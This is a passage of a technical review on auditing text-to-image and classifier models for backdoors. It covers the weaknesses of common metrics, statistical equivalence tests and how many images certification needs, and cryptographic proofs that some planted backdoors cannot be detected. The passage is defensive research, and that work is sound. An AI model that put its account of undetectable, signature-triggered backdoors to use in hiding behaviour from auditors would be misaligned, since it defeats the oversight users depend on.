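FID in these papers measures the distance between a model's images and real photographs. It doesn't measure the distance between the backdoored model and the clean one. Two towns can both be 25 kilometres from the capital and still be 50 kilometres apart, and the same is true here. The square root of FID is a distance in the mathematical sense, so the triangle inequality gives limits on how far apart two models can be:

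$$\big(\sqrt{F_1}-\sqrt{F_2}\big)^2\;\le\;F_{12}\;\le\;\big(\sqrt{F_1}+\sqrt{F_2}\big)^2.$$

Here $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the two models' FIDs against the photographs, and $F_{12}$ is the FID between the models themselves. VillanDiffusion's FID is 24.48 and the clean model's is 24.49, so $F_{12}$ could be anything from almost zero to about 98. Equal scores against photographs therefore don't establish even a population match. To establish one, a defender has to compare the two models' images directly, as Laria and colleagues did for fine-tuned models.

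Struppek and colleagues put up to 32 target-prompt backdoors into a single text encoder. As they added more, the FID improved, but the embeddings of clean prompts drifted further from the original encoder's. A better FID therefore doesn't guarantee that a backdoored encoder matches the original more closely.

FID also depends on how many images a tester generates. Suppose two pools of $n$ and $m$ independent images come from exactly the same model, whose image vectors have covariance $\Sigma$. Chance alone makes their average vectors differ, and the expected value of the first term in FID is

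$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_2\|^2=\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right),$$

which is above zero and doubles if both pools are half as large. The covariance term suffers too. The standard version of FID describes each image by 2,048 numbers, and 1,000 images can reveal spread in at most 999 directions. In the other 1,049 directions the estimated spread is zero, whatever the true value. This may explain part of the gap between clean FIDs of about 17, which Struppek and colleagues measured with 10,000 generated images, and 24.49, which comes from 5,000 captions. Even the file format can have an effect. Struppek and colleagues saved their images as PNG files to avoid distortions from compression.

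The 2,048 numbers come from Inception, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, such as dog breeds. FID can only detect changes that affect these numbers. Changing a dog's breed in an image probably affects them more than changing the slogan on a T-shirt, although the attacker may care about the slogan.

Rare failures are hard to detect even in an FID computed directly between the two models. If a share $\delta$ of the prompts gives wrong images, and the average vector of those images shifts by $d$, the average of the whole pool moves by $\delta d$. The first term of FID grows by $\delta^2\|d\|^2$. With 1% of prompts affected and $\|d\|^2=300$, this adds 0.03, far less than the variation between seeds in the semantic attack's results.

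### What LPIPS and CLIP score can hide

LPIPS makes the right comparison, between the backdoored model and the clean one, but the papers report only its average over all prompts. An average of 0.18 could mean that every image changed slightly. If two unrelated pictures score about 0.7, it could also mean that a quarter of the prompts now produce unrelated pictures and the rest produce exactly the same pictures as before. The first case might be harmless drift, but the second would be a serious failure. Publishing the full spread of scores, or at least the worst 1%, would distinguish the two cases.

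LPIPS can also be misleadingly high when two models produce the same images for a prompt but from different seeds. VillanDiffusion's LPIPS of 0.67 rules out the two models producing matching images from the same seed, but they may still produce the same set of images for each prompt. Checking this would require generating many images per prompt with each model and comparing the two sets, and none of these scores is based on such a comparison.

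The CLIP score compares a model's images with the prompt, not with the clean model's images. In the test with a clean baseline, Rickrolling, EvilEdit and BadT2I all scored higher than the clean model. These half-point differences are more likely to be noise, or the result of image changes that happen to raise the CLIP score slightly, than a sign that the backdoors improved the model.

CLIP scores are also hard to compare between papers, because CLIP comes in several sizes. Lin and colleagues used a large version, ViT-L/14, while Struppek and colleagues used the smaller ViT-B/32 to check whether triggered images matched their targets. The scores may also miss some errors, because Stable Diffusion v1.5 itself uses a CLIP text encoder to process prompts. If CLIP represents two prompts in almost the same way, the model may confuse them and the score may not reflect the mistake.

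### The missing control

All these comparisons are between a backdoored model and the untouched original, but many suspect models have also had legitimate extra training. An LPIPS of 0.2 would be informative only if legitimate fine-tuning typically gave a much lower or much higher value. None of the four papers includes a control in which the same base model is fine-tuned without a backdoor and given the same tests. Laria and colleagues' experiments suggest that such a model would also differ from the original.

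A fair control would copy the attack's training as closely as possible. For the object-replacement version of BadT2I, Lin and colleagues used 500 training samples and 8,000 steps. The control could train on the same pictures, with accurate captions, for the same number of steps. For EvilEdit, the control could use the same editing method to make a harmless change. If the control also had an LPIPS of about 0.2, the difference from the original model would come from the training or editing and would not be evidence of a backdoor.

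Two existing results suggest roughly what such a control might find. The first is the pruning experiment, which started from a backdoored model with an FID of 23.83 and an LPIPS of 0.33. The lightest pruning, at a ratio of 0.1, raised these to 27.06 and 0.42, and the backdoor still worked 98% of the time. This routine change raised FID by 3.2 points, while six of the seven backdoors in the same paper changed it by less than 0.7.

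The second comes from Jiang and colleagues, who installed their backdoor in nine combinations of text encoders and denoisers, including parts that other developers had adapted for anime or a particular artistic style. FID ranged from 17.58 to 19.33 and the CLIP score from 25.13 to 27.86. This isn't a clean control either, because all nine combinations contained the backdoor. But the choice of legitimate parts changed the CLIP score by up to 2.7 points, about four times the largest drop the backdoor caused in their comparison with the clean model.

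## How many images would it take to certify clean behaviour?

Published comparisons of backdoored and clean models typically use 5,000 to 10,000 images and report an average. A certificate also needs an error bound. To set one, a defender has to decide what the test should prove and how large a deviation to tolerate, then calculate how many images would rule out anything larger.

### Why finding no difference proves little

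The usual test for comparing two sets of samples starts from the null hypothesis that both come from the same distribution, and rejects it if the samples differ by more than chance would explain. If the test doesn't reject it, the distributions may be equal, or the tester may have collected too few samples to show a difference. For example, if a model draws the wrong thing for one prompt in 100, someone who tries ten random prompts will see nothing wrong about 90% of the time.

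Large samples cause the opposite problem. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, note that with enough data the usual test eventually rejects almost any pair, because no two real distributions are exactly equal. They propose equivalence tests, which reverse the burden of proof. If $D$ is a distance between the two models' distributions $P$ and $\hat P$, and $\theta$ is the largest distance the defender will tolerate, the hypotheses are

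$$H_0: D(P,\hat P)\ge\theta\qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1: D(P,\hat P)<\theta.$$

The defender assumes that the suspect model differs from the reference by more than a set tolerance, and certifies it only if the images give strong evidence against this. At the 5% significance level, the test certifies a model outside the tolerance at most 5% of the time. If the defender uses too few images, the likely result is therefore no certificate rather than false reassurance. Drug researchers adopted such tests early to show that a cheaper new drug works about as well as an established one.

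*Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) proposes a compromise that takes as its null hypothesis that the distance lies within the tolerance. Harmless differences then no longer lead to rejection just because the sample is large. But the paper treats a failure to reject as showing that the distance is within tolerance, so almost any distance will still pass if the sample is small.

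### The kernel two-sample test

Both kinds of test need a distance that a tester can estimate from samples. A common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a kernel, a function $k(x,x')$ that scores how alike two images are, for example from 0 for very different images to 1 for identical ones. If $x$ and $x'$ are random images from the reference, and $y$ and $y'$ are random images from the suspect model, then

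$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y).$$

If the two distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. A crude kernel might give 1 when two images show the same animal and 0 otherwise. If the reference draws dogs half the time and cats the other half, while the suspect draws dogs 60% of the time and cats 40%, the average is 0.50 for pairs of reference images, 0.52 for pairs of suspect images and 0.50 for mixed pairs. The squared MMD is then 0.02, and the MMD is about 0.14.

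The usual test for equality then has four steps:

1. Draw prompts at random from the chosen distribution $D$ and generate images from both models.
2. Convert each image into a vector of features and compute the MMD between the two pools.
3. Shuffle all the images together, split them into two new pools and compute the MMD again. Repeat this about 1,000 times to see what chance alone would produce.
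4. Conclude that the models differ if the original MMD is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a test of this kind to check whether companies were serving Meta's language models as released or in altered versions. The companies offered the models through an API, an online interface that returns outputs but hides the weights. The test's kernel counts the positions at which two texts agree, and it compares only texts that answer the same prompt. Opposite changes on different prompts therefore can't cancel out the way they can in a pooled comparison.

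With 25 prompts and an average of 10 samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models, so a typical altered model would pass more than one time in five. The test flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints, and each audit cost less than $1. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which ran the same test on third-party services claiming to offer well-known language models, warns against treating a pass as proof of faithful service.

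Harmless fine-tuning can also make a model fail the test. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 1,000 samples, the test detected the change more than half the time after a single pass through the data, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

*The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026), which tests whether Stable Diffusion v1.4 has memorised particular training images, shows that a badly chosen baseline can cause many false positives. One natural design generates pictures from an image's caption and checks whether they resemble that image more than they resemble random images. This design flagged 596 of 2,365 control images that the model had not memorised, because a caption describes its own image better than it describes a random one. When a suspect model has been fine-tuned, the original model may be a similarly poor baseline.

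### Turning the kernel test into a certificate

The shuffling step doesn't work for an equivalence test. Shuffled pools imitate two identical models, while the null hypothesis now concerns models at least $\theta$ apart. Liu and Gandy instead estimate how far each pool is likely to be from the distribution that produced it. They resample each pool from itself, so that some images appear twice and others drop out, and measure the MMD between the resampled pool and the original. They add the results for the two pools, repeat this many times, and find the value $\eta$ that 95% of the sums stay below. The defender certifies a match if

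$$\mathrm{MMD}_{\text{observed}}+\eta<\theta.$$

This works because the true distance between the models can't exceed the observed distance plus the sampling errors of the two pools. The proof covers only the limit of very large samples, but in Liu and Gandy's experiments, which included images of handwritten digits, the error rate stayed under control with finite samples. A simpler version of the test, based on the normal distribution, too often certified digit images that were outside the tolerance.

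Someone still has to choose the tolerance $\theta$. Liu and Gandy suggest the smallest value at which two identical models would pass with a chosen probability, such as 80%. Each pool of $n$ images has a sampling error of roughly $1/\sqrt n$. There are two pools, and the rule allows for their errors twice, so the smallest workable tolerance is around $4/\sqrt n$.

With 10,000 images per model, the tolerance is 0.04. Suppose a share $\delta$ of the suspect's images is wrong and the rest match the reference. The MMD is then $\delta$ times the distance between the wrong images and the right ones, which is at most $\sqrt2$ for a kernel that runs from 0 to 1. A tolerance of 0.04 therefore allows at least 2.8% of the images to be wrong. Reducing this to 0.1% would take about 8 million images from each model, because halving the tolerance requires four times as many images.

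Liu and Gandy's rule gives the tolerance a sample can support, but that tolerance may be looser than users should accept. Known distances between models can help users choose a tolerance. Gao and colleagues found that one provider's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, was. For image models, the distances among benign fine-tuned versions could provide a similar scale.

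### From language models to images

Gao and colleagues left image generators to future work. Applying their method directly would take a lot of computation, because it needs several images for every prompt. *PromptSplit* (Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia, 2026) avoids this by multiplying a kernel for prompt similarity by one for image similarity, which lets the comparison combine evidence from related prompts. It looks for groups of prompts on which two models disagree, as when one model draws women for "person" and the other draws men. It gives no error bound on the remaining prompts, and a trigger that appears in only one sampled prompt is unlikely to stand out as a group.

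Yao and Juarez (2026), in *FARE*, try to identify which generator an API is using. They judge one image at a time, partly because a dishonest provider could hide a few substituted images in a large batch. They train a detector on 100,000 images from an approved generator, then use another 10,000 to set a threshold that wrongly rejects about 1% of that generator's images. A run of 10,000 genuine images would therefore produce about 100 false alarms. Because the detector is trained on whatever generator the auditor approves, it would also accept a model that already had a backdoor when it was approved.

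*Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs only 10 images to verify a claimed model. The method searches for prompts near the boundary between two concepts, where the claimed model sometimes produces, say, a corgi and sometimes a bagel, while other models give consistent results. These prompts achieved an average accuracy of 0.96 on five models, compared with 0.17 for ordinary prompts. Carefully chosen prompts can evidently reveal differences that random ones miss, but they are not a random sample of what users type, so the result does not bound how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use.

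### Why images need a feature space

The number of samples needed for a comparison depends on how many outcomes are possible. Gao and colleagues cite a 2014 paper on this question by Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues. For distributions over $K$ outcomes, the best possible test needs a number of samples proportional to

$$\max\!\left(\frac{K^{2/3}}{\varepsilon^{4/3}},\frac{K^{1/2}}{\varepsilon^{2}}\right)$$

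to tell equal distributions from ones at least $\varepsilon$ apart, where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. An equivalence test has to tell nearly equal distributions from clearly different ones, which is harder. For fixed tolerances, the number of samples then grows almost in proportion to $K$, as $K/\log K$.

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 brightness values with 256 levels each, so there are $256^{786{,}432}$ possible images. Even the square root of this number is far more images than any test could generate. If the tester instead sorts the images into 1,000 categories and sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.01, the formula gives about 316,000 images, multiplied by an unknown constant.

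The Wasserstein distance has a similar problem, because its sampling error in $d$ dimensions can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of images. At that rate, halving the error in 20 dimensions would take about a million times as many images. The sampling error of MMD shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ whatever the dimension, but a kernel that compares raw pixels can rate two pictures as completely different when the only change is that a dog has moved slightly to the left. Testers therefore convert images into features first.

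The choice of features decides which differences the test can detect. Gao and colleagues point out that coarse features can give an MMD of zero for two different distributions, while a kernel that can detect every difference may have little power in small samples. A text-to-image model may also need a separate comparison for each kind of prompt or style, according to *Distributional Statistics Restore Training Data Auditability in One-step Distilled Diffusion Models* (2025), which uses MMD to check what data a model was trained on.

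Simpler questions, such as which base model a suspect model came from, need far fewer images. *CSF* (2026) chooses among six base models by describing images as lists of probabilities and measuring the Wasserstein distance between those lists. This takes 1,260 images per model, which would cost about $50 at the paper's figure of $0.04 per image for OpenAI's DALL-E 3.

### What a clean run of prompts proves

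A defender who can compare images one pair at a time can use a much simpler calculation. Draw $n$ prompts at random from $D$, with new starting noise for each, and run both models with the same seed. Then count the pairs that differ by more than a tolerance fixed in advance. If the true deviation rate is $p$, the probability of finding no deviations is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

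because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Random prompts, all without a deviation | 95% upper bound on the deviation rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

If the true rate were above 0.03%, fewer than 5% of tests with 10,000 prompts would find no deviations. For 99% confidence, the bound rises to about $4.6/n$.

A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts, compared with about 8 million images per model for the pooled MMD test. It takes fewer because the shared seed removes the need to estimate the natural variety of each model's images. *DiFR* (2025) makes the same point about language models, whose generation is nearly deterministic once the seed is fixed.

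This only helps if the two models match image by image, and benign fine-tuning can prevent that. Suppose harmless drift pushes 1% of pairs over the tolerance. A test of 10,000 prompts would then find about 100 deviations, and the upper bound would be about 1.2% instead of 0.03%. A person could review the 100 pairs and dismiss the harmless ones, but the bound would then depend on that person's judgement. Widening the tolerance would leave fewer pairs to check but could miss small targets, such as a logo in one corner.

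The bound also applies to combinations of prompt and noise seed, since each prompt gets only one image. If an affected prompt produces the target on 18% of seeds, as some incomplete triggers do in the semantic attack, a bound of 0.03% on images allows up to 0.17% of prompts to be affected.

The result also doesn't carry over to prompts from a different source. A test on English prompts from hobbyists gives no bound for a company whose customers write in Polish. If the model is behind an API, the provider could recognise the test and answer it with a different model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore requires test prompts that look like ordinary traffic. A defender who has downloaded the model avoids this problem, because the weights can't change during the test.

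### The cost of hitting a trigger

The same formula gives the number of random prompts a tester needs to include a trigger by chance. If a share $q$ of prompts in $D$ contains the trigger, about $3/q$ prompts give a 95% chance of including it at least once. At one prompt in 10,000, that is about 30,000 prompts. At two seconds per image, one graphics card could generate the suspect's images in under 17 hours. Generating the reference's images too would double the time.

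To detect misbehaviour that occurs on one prompt in a billion, the tester needs about 3 billion images from the suspect model alone. At two seconds each, generating them would take about 190 years on one graphics card. A thousand cards could finish in about ten weeks, but at $0.04 an image the test would cost $120 million.

These figures assume that every triggered prompt produces the target and that the tester notices it. If the target appears on only 18% of seeds, the first case takes about 167,000 images instead of 30,000. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) examines a related audit, which checks whether a shared model can draw a particular character or logo. It warns that such audits need prompts that produce the content and a detector that recognises it, and that both often fail for models tuned by online communities.

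An attacker who chooses a rarer trigger affects fewer people, but the backdoor is harder to find. Random sampling will find it if ordinary users often type the trigger, but not if they never do. In that case, someone has to supply the trigger to activate the backdoor.

Between these extremes, a rare trigger can still fire many times if the model is very popular. A trigger that appears in one prompt out of a million has only a 3% chance of appearing in a test of 30,000 prompts. If people then used the model 10 billion times, the trigger would fire about 10,000 times. After a clean run of $n$ prompts, the expected number of deviations over $U$ later uses could still be as high as $3U/n$. A test that is adequate for a small company's private model may therefore be far too small for a public one.

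A trigger can also be rare overall but common in one group's prompts. Suppose architects write 0.1% of all prompts, and a tenth of their prompts contain the trigger. Finding it takes about 30,000 prompts from the general population but only about 30 from architects. Defenders who know which users matter most can therefore test far fewer prompts by sampling those users' prompts separately.

### Certified detectors for image classifiers

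For classifiers, a defender can get a different kind of guarantee without finding the trigger. In *CBD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) built a detector that provably flags any backdoor that meets a stated condition. They assume that a practical trigger changes the image only slightly and keeps working when the image is noisy. Noisy copies of a triggered image should then still get the attacker's label, and because that image is close to the original, some noisy copies of the original should get the label too.

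The detector takes one correctly labelled image from each class, makes 1,024 copies of it with random noise added, and records the share of copies the classifier assigns to each label. It averages these shares over the images and uses the largest average as the model's score. A benign classifier with four well-separated classes would score close to a quarter, while a backdoor raises the share of the attacker's label. To set a threshold, Xiang and colleagues trained 50 or 100 benign classifiers on a small clean dataset, although 10 worked nearly as well. The detector flags a classifier if its score is high enough compared with those of the benign classifiers.

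The guarantee depends on the trigger's size $\Delta$, measured as the largest distance between an image and its triggered version. It also depends on $\pi$, the smallest share of noisy triggered copies that still get the attacker's label for any of the chosen images. If $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $s$ is the alarm threshold and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, detection is certain when

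$$\Delta<\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(\pi)-\Phi^{-1}(s)\big).$$

With $\sigma=1$ and a threshold of 0.4, a trigger that survives noise 95% of the time is certain to cause an alarm if its size is below 1.90. If it survives only 70% of the time, the limit falls to 0.78.

Xiang and colleagues tested this on four image datasets, using random-pattern triggers of size 0.75 or less. The detector caught 100%, 100%, 98% and 72% of the attacks, and detection was guaranteed for 98%, 84%, 98% and 40%. The method did less well on larger, more visible triggers. When the trigger was a small square pasted on traffic signs, it detected up to 90% of the backdoored models but could guarantee detection for at most 15%.

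The best results required discarding the highest fifth of the benign scores as outliers, which lowers the threshold and allows more false alarms. With this step, the proven limit on the false alarm rate approaches 24% instead of 5% as the number of benign classifiers grows. In one comparison, the observed rate was 0% on two datasets and 25% on CIFAR-10.

A negative result from this detector rules out only backdoors with a single trigger that is small and resistant to noise, so it doesn't certify that a classifier is clean. The defender also can't check whether an unknown trigger fits that description. The theory doesn't cover attacks with several triggers or target labels. The detector also misses WaNet, an attack that uses subtle triggers specific to each image, although Xiang and colleagues found that adding noise to the input and taking a majority vote weakened that attack.

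It is unclear whether anyone has published an equivalent for text-to-image models. *FARE* and *PromptSplit* don't guarantee the detection of any class of backdoor, and Xiang and colleagues' proof doesn't carry over directly. The proof needs a fixed list of labels, and a generated image has none, although a separate classifier could assign some. It also measures a trigger by how much it changes an image, while a text trigger replaces characters or words. A defender could add noise to the text embedding, but even a one-letter change might move the embedding too far for the guarantee to apply. Almost no one could afford to train a hundred text-to-image models from scratch to set the threshold, though a hundred small benign LoRAs might be affordable.

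## Would a verified match rule out a backdoor?

Even if a defender proved that a suspect model generates exactly the same image as a benign reference for every clean input, the suspect model could still contain a backdoor, because a backdoor takes effect only when the input contains the trigger.

### From clean inputs to triggered ones

The argument has three premises. A backdoor changes what a model draws when the input contains the trigger. A match on clean inputs covers only inputs without the trigger. And a model's behaviour without the trigger doesn't determine its behaviour with it. The first two are true by definition. If $T$ is the set of triggered inputs, we can write down a model that has both a perfect match and a backdoor:

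$$\hat M(y,\epsilon)=\begin{cases}\text{the attacker's target} & \text{if }(y,\epsilon)\in T,\\ M(y,\epsilon) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This model's backdoor works every time, yet on clean inputs the model is at distance zero from the reference, whether the defender compares images seed by seed, prompt by prompt or in one pool.

The third premise is the most open to dispute. The formula defines a function, but a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so it may be impossible to change its response to the trigger without slightly changing the images it generates from clean prompts. The LPIPS values of about 0.2 for Rickrolling, EvilEdit and BadT2I are consistent with this. But the personalisation attack that adds one new word to the dictionary is a counterexample, since clean prompts never use the new entry. Even when a backdoor does change clean images, the change may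 look like the drift from ordinary fine-tuning.

A match on every input, including triggered ones, would rule out a backdoor, because the suspect would then be as benign as the reference. But Stable Diffusion v1.5 reads up to 75 tokens from a vocabulary of about 49,000, which allows roughly $10^{352}$ different prompts for each seed, too many to test. If the outputs or the weights contained clues about which prompts make the models disagree, a search might find one without trying them all. Cryptographers have studied whether such a search must succeed, mostly for classifiers.

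### A trigger that no search can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. A corrupt firm could sell customers tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on past applications, but the question is whether any test could reveal the backdoor.

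To make this precise, they compare an honest training procedure, which produces a model $h$, with a malicious one, which produces a model $\tilde h$ and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can alter any input slightly and change the model's output. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $A$, which answers 1 for "backdoored" and 0 for "clean", satisfies

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\big|\le \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

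Here $n$ is the security parameter, which grows with the size of the secret, and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ is a quantity that shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every fixed $c$. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some power of $n$. In other words, the test flags backdoored models hardly more often than clean ones.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the tester's access to the model. Under black-box undetectability, the tester can submit any inputs and see the outputs. Under white-box undetectability, the tester has the complete model, including every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a much weaker version for a tester who sees only averages over ordinary data, such as the expected error. A defender who relies on average LPIPS or CLIP scores is in roughly that position.

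Their black-box theorem covers every training procedure for classifiers and models that output a single number. It relies on digital signatures, which phones use to check that a software update comes from its maker. The maker signs the update with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures on many others.

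In the backdoored model, the trigger is a valid signature contained in the input. On all other inputs, the model gives exactly the same output as the original. If forging signatures is infeasible, an efficient tester can't find an input on which the two models differ, because finding one would mean forging a valid signature.

This assumes that secure signatures exist, which is a mild assumption by the standards of cryptography. They exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on such functions.

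Passing a test on 10 billion inputs is no stronger evidence against such a backdoor than passing one on 10,000. Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a simplified version that uses a checksum instead of a signature. An input chosen in advance has a $2^{-n}$ chance of activating this version. With $n=2048$, their example value, the chance is less than one in $10^{616}$.

The signature version is also "non-replicable", meaning that seeing many triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make a new one. A trigger such as "beautiful cat" is replicable, because anyone who notices the phrase in one triggered prompt can put it in another. With a signature, a defender who found a triggered input in a log could show that the model misbehaves on it, but could not use it to trigger the backdoor on a different input.

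White-box access helps only partly. Even someone with all the weights cannot efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. But the network has to contain components that check signatures, and Goldwasser and colleagues accept that someone who reads the model may notice them. Trigger inversion, the search for an input that acts as a trigger, would therefore fail on this model, though simply inspecting its structure might reveal the backdoor.

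### Can the weights give the backdoor away?

For some networks, reading the weights doesn't help either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove white-box undetectability for random Fourier features, a method that trains classifiers of the form

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big).$$

The honest procedure draws the vectors $g_i$ and the offsets $b_i$ at random and trains only the weights $w_i$. The malicious procedure uses the same data and training and changes only the random numbers, which still look like ordinary draws but contain a faint regular pattern along a secret direction. Detecting that pattern is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers consider these problems hard enough to base new encryption standards on them, intended to resist quantum computers. A second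 construction, for networks with one hidden layer of a more common type, relies on the hardness of a different problem, called Sparse PCA.

These backdoors are easier to copy than the signature version. In the Fourier construction, the attacker adds the same secret vector to every input, so anyone who has one triggered input and its original can work out the secret. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also object, in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, that people without the secret can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better. So even if the backdoor is impossible to detect, it gives its owner no special power.

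Modern networks have many trained layers, so later work has tried to go beyond this simple case. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) allows any training method but assumes that the honest developer obfuscates the finished network before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how. The paper uses a strong form, indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that the obfuscated versions of two programs with identical behaviour look alike to any efficient observer. If this form of obfuscation and one-way functions both exist, every such training pipeline can be given a backdoor that is white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

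Cryptographers have candidate constructions for indistinguishability obfuscation, but they are far too slow for real networks, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions "purely theoretical". The assumption about the honest developer is also unrealistic for models on Hugging Face or Civitai, where people publish ordinary weights and an obfuscated network would stand out whether or not it had a backdoor.

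Choudhary and colleagues come closer to practice with pre-trained image classifiers. Their backdoored version has the same kind of random noise in its weights as their benign reference, plus a weak signal along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates. To tell the two apart, a detector has to solve Sparse PCA, which asks whether a set of random vectors comes from

$$\mathcal N(0,I)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathcal N(0,I+\theta vv^{T}),$$

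where $v$ is an unknown direction with few non-zero entries and $\theta$ is the strength of the signal. The vectors in the second case spread slightly more along $v$ than in other directions. If the signal is weak enough, researchers believe that no efficient method can detect it, although an unlimited search through all possible directions could.

The proof turns any successful detector into a solution to Sparse PCA. It adds the random vectors from a Sparse PCA problem to the classifier's weights and runs the detector on the resulting model. That model is backdoored if the vectors contain a hidden direction and is a clean reference model otherwise, so the detector's output shows whether the direction is present. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the advantage of any efficient detector tends to zero as the network's layers get wider. They can't say how fast, so the theorem doesn't give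 a numerical bound for a network of a particular size.

They also tested the attack on three kinds of network and three image datasets, with ten random seeds each. Three existing detectors, which all try to reconstruct a trigger, had an average distinguishing advantage of 0.12. This is the absolute difference between the share of backdoored models a detector flags and the share of clean models it flags. Because the difference is absolute, even guessing scores above zero on average. If each comparison used ten backdoored and ten clean models, as the ten seeds suggest, flagging models by coin toss would average about 0.18, so a score of 0.12 is consistent with the detectors having no ability to tell the two apart.

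All these guarantees assume that the detector has limited computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues remove this assumption for a certain class of networks. They prove that the backdoored and honest models are close in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. This limits every test, however long it runs. The network has to meet three conditions:

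- Its first layer is a random matrix that compresses $n$ input numbers to $m$ and stays fixed during training.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences between their inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values.

The distance is then at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses its input a hundredfold, this is roughly 0.1, so a test classifying an even mix of honest and backdoored models would be right about 55% of the time at best. Bogdanov and colleagues show that the limit is nearly tight, since an efficient test can achieve an advantage of about $\sqrt{m/n}$. Reducing this advantage to 0.01 would take ten-thousandfold compression.

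The backdoor lets an attacker who holds a secret take any input and find a distant one that gives almost the same output, though the attacker doesn't choose that output. Honest models contain such pairs too, because the first layer compresses its input so heavily, but nobody can find them efficiently. The attacker chooses the secret first and then draws a matrix to fit it. The matrix looks like any other because most random matrices have nearly the same number of possible secrets.

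This suggests that a backdoor need not be a property of the model. Here the same weights could have come from an honest trainer or a malicious one, and the only difference is whether somebody knows the secret, which examining the weights can't reveal.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

The cryptographic theorems concern particular backdoors. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) examines whether one detector could work against every backdoor that an attacker can plant by poisoning training data. The attacker may replace a share $\gamma$ of the $N$ training examples with poisoned ones. The detector receives the trained model and some clean data, and must decide whether the training data contained poisoned examples.

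They prove that the task is impossible even for a detector with far more information, which sees the whole training set and knows the exact distribution of clean examples. Let $|\mathcal X|$ be the number of possible training examples and $\alpha$ the error rate the defender will accept. The clean and poisoned distributions may overlap by at most $\beta$, so a small $\beta$ means that they are almost completely distinct. A detector that works for every such pair of distributions then needs

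$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 2\alpha}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2\alpha)^2}{4}+(\beta|\mathcal X|-1)\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}.$$

If there are infinitely many possible examples, no finite training set is large enough, and the best guaranteed error rate is 50%, the same as guessing. If the number of possible examples $|\mathcal X|$ is large but finite, the required training set size $N$ grows with its square root. Intuitively, a sample with no repeats gives little evidence about which of many possible distributions produced it.

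Pichler and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the size of the training set for an error rate of 10% and an overlap of 0.001. The bound is $10^{3697}$ examples for the small colour images of CIFAR-10 and only about 60 for Iris, a table of flower measurements with few possible entries. For colour images of 512 by 512 pixels, the same formula gives a number with almost 950,000 digits, even without counting the captions.

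In a small demonstration, Pichler and colleagues replaced about half of 150 training examples with poisoned ones designed to fool a particular statistical test. The test gave a p-value of 0.24, so the poisoning went undetected. If the detector is also given the distribution of poisoned examples, it only has to choose between two known distributions, which is a standard problem with a known best solution. The researchers therefore argue that a detector has to make assumptions about the attacker or the data.

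Their worst-case result shows that, for any given detector, some clean distribution and some attack defeat it. That distribution may not resemble real photographs and captions, so a detector designed only for those might do much better. Their definition also treats a model as backdoored whenever its training data contained poison, even if the model learned nothing from it, so a defender who cares only about behaviour has a somewhat different problem.

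### Do the theorems cover text-to-image models?

None of these five papers proves its result for a text-to-image model, but some of the arguments carry over better than others.

| Result | What the detector sees | Models covered | Carries over to text-to-image models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | inputs and outputs | any classifier, or any model that outputs one number | the argument does, but a signature is hard to fit in a prompt |
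| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | all weights | networks with one hidden layer | no |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | all weights | networks obfuscated before release | in principle |
| Choudhary and colleagues | all weights | image classifiers that end in fully connected layers | only the Sparse PCA step |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | all weights | networks with a fixed random first layer | no |
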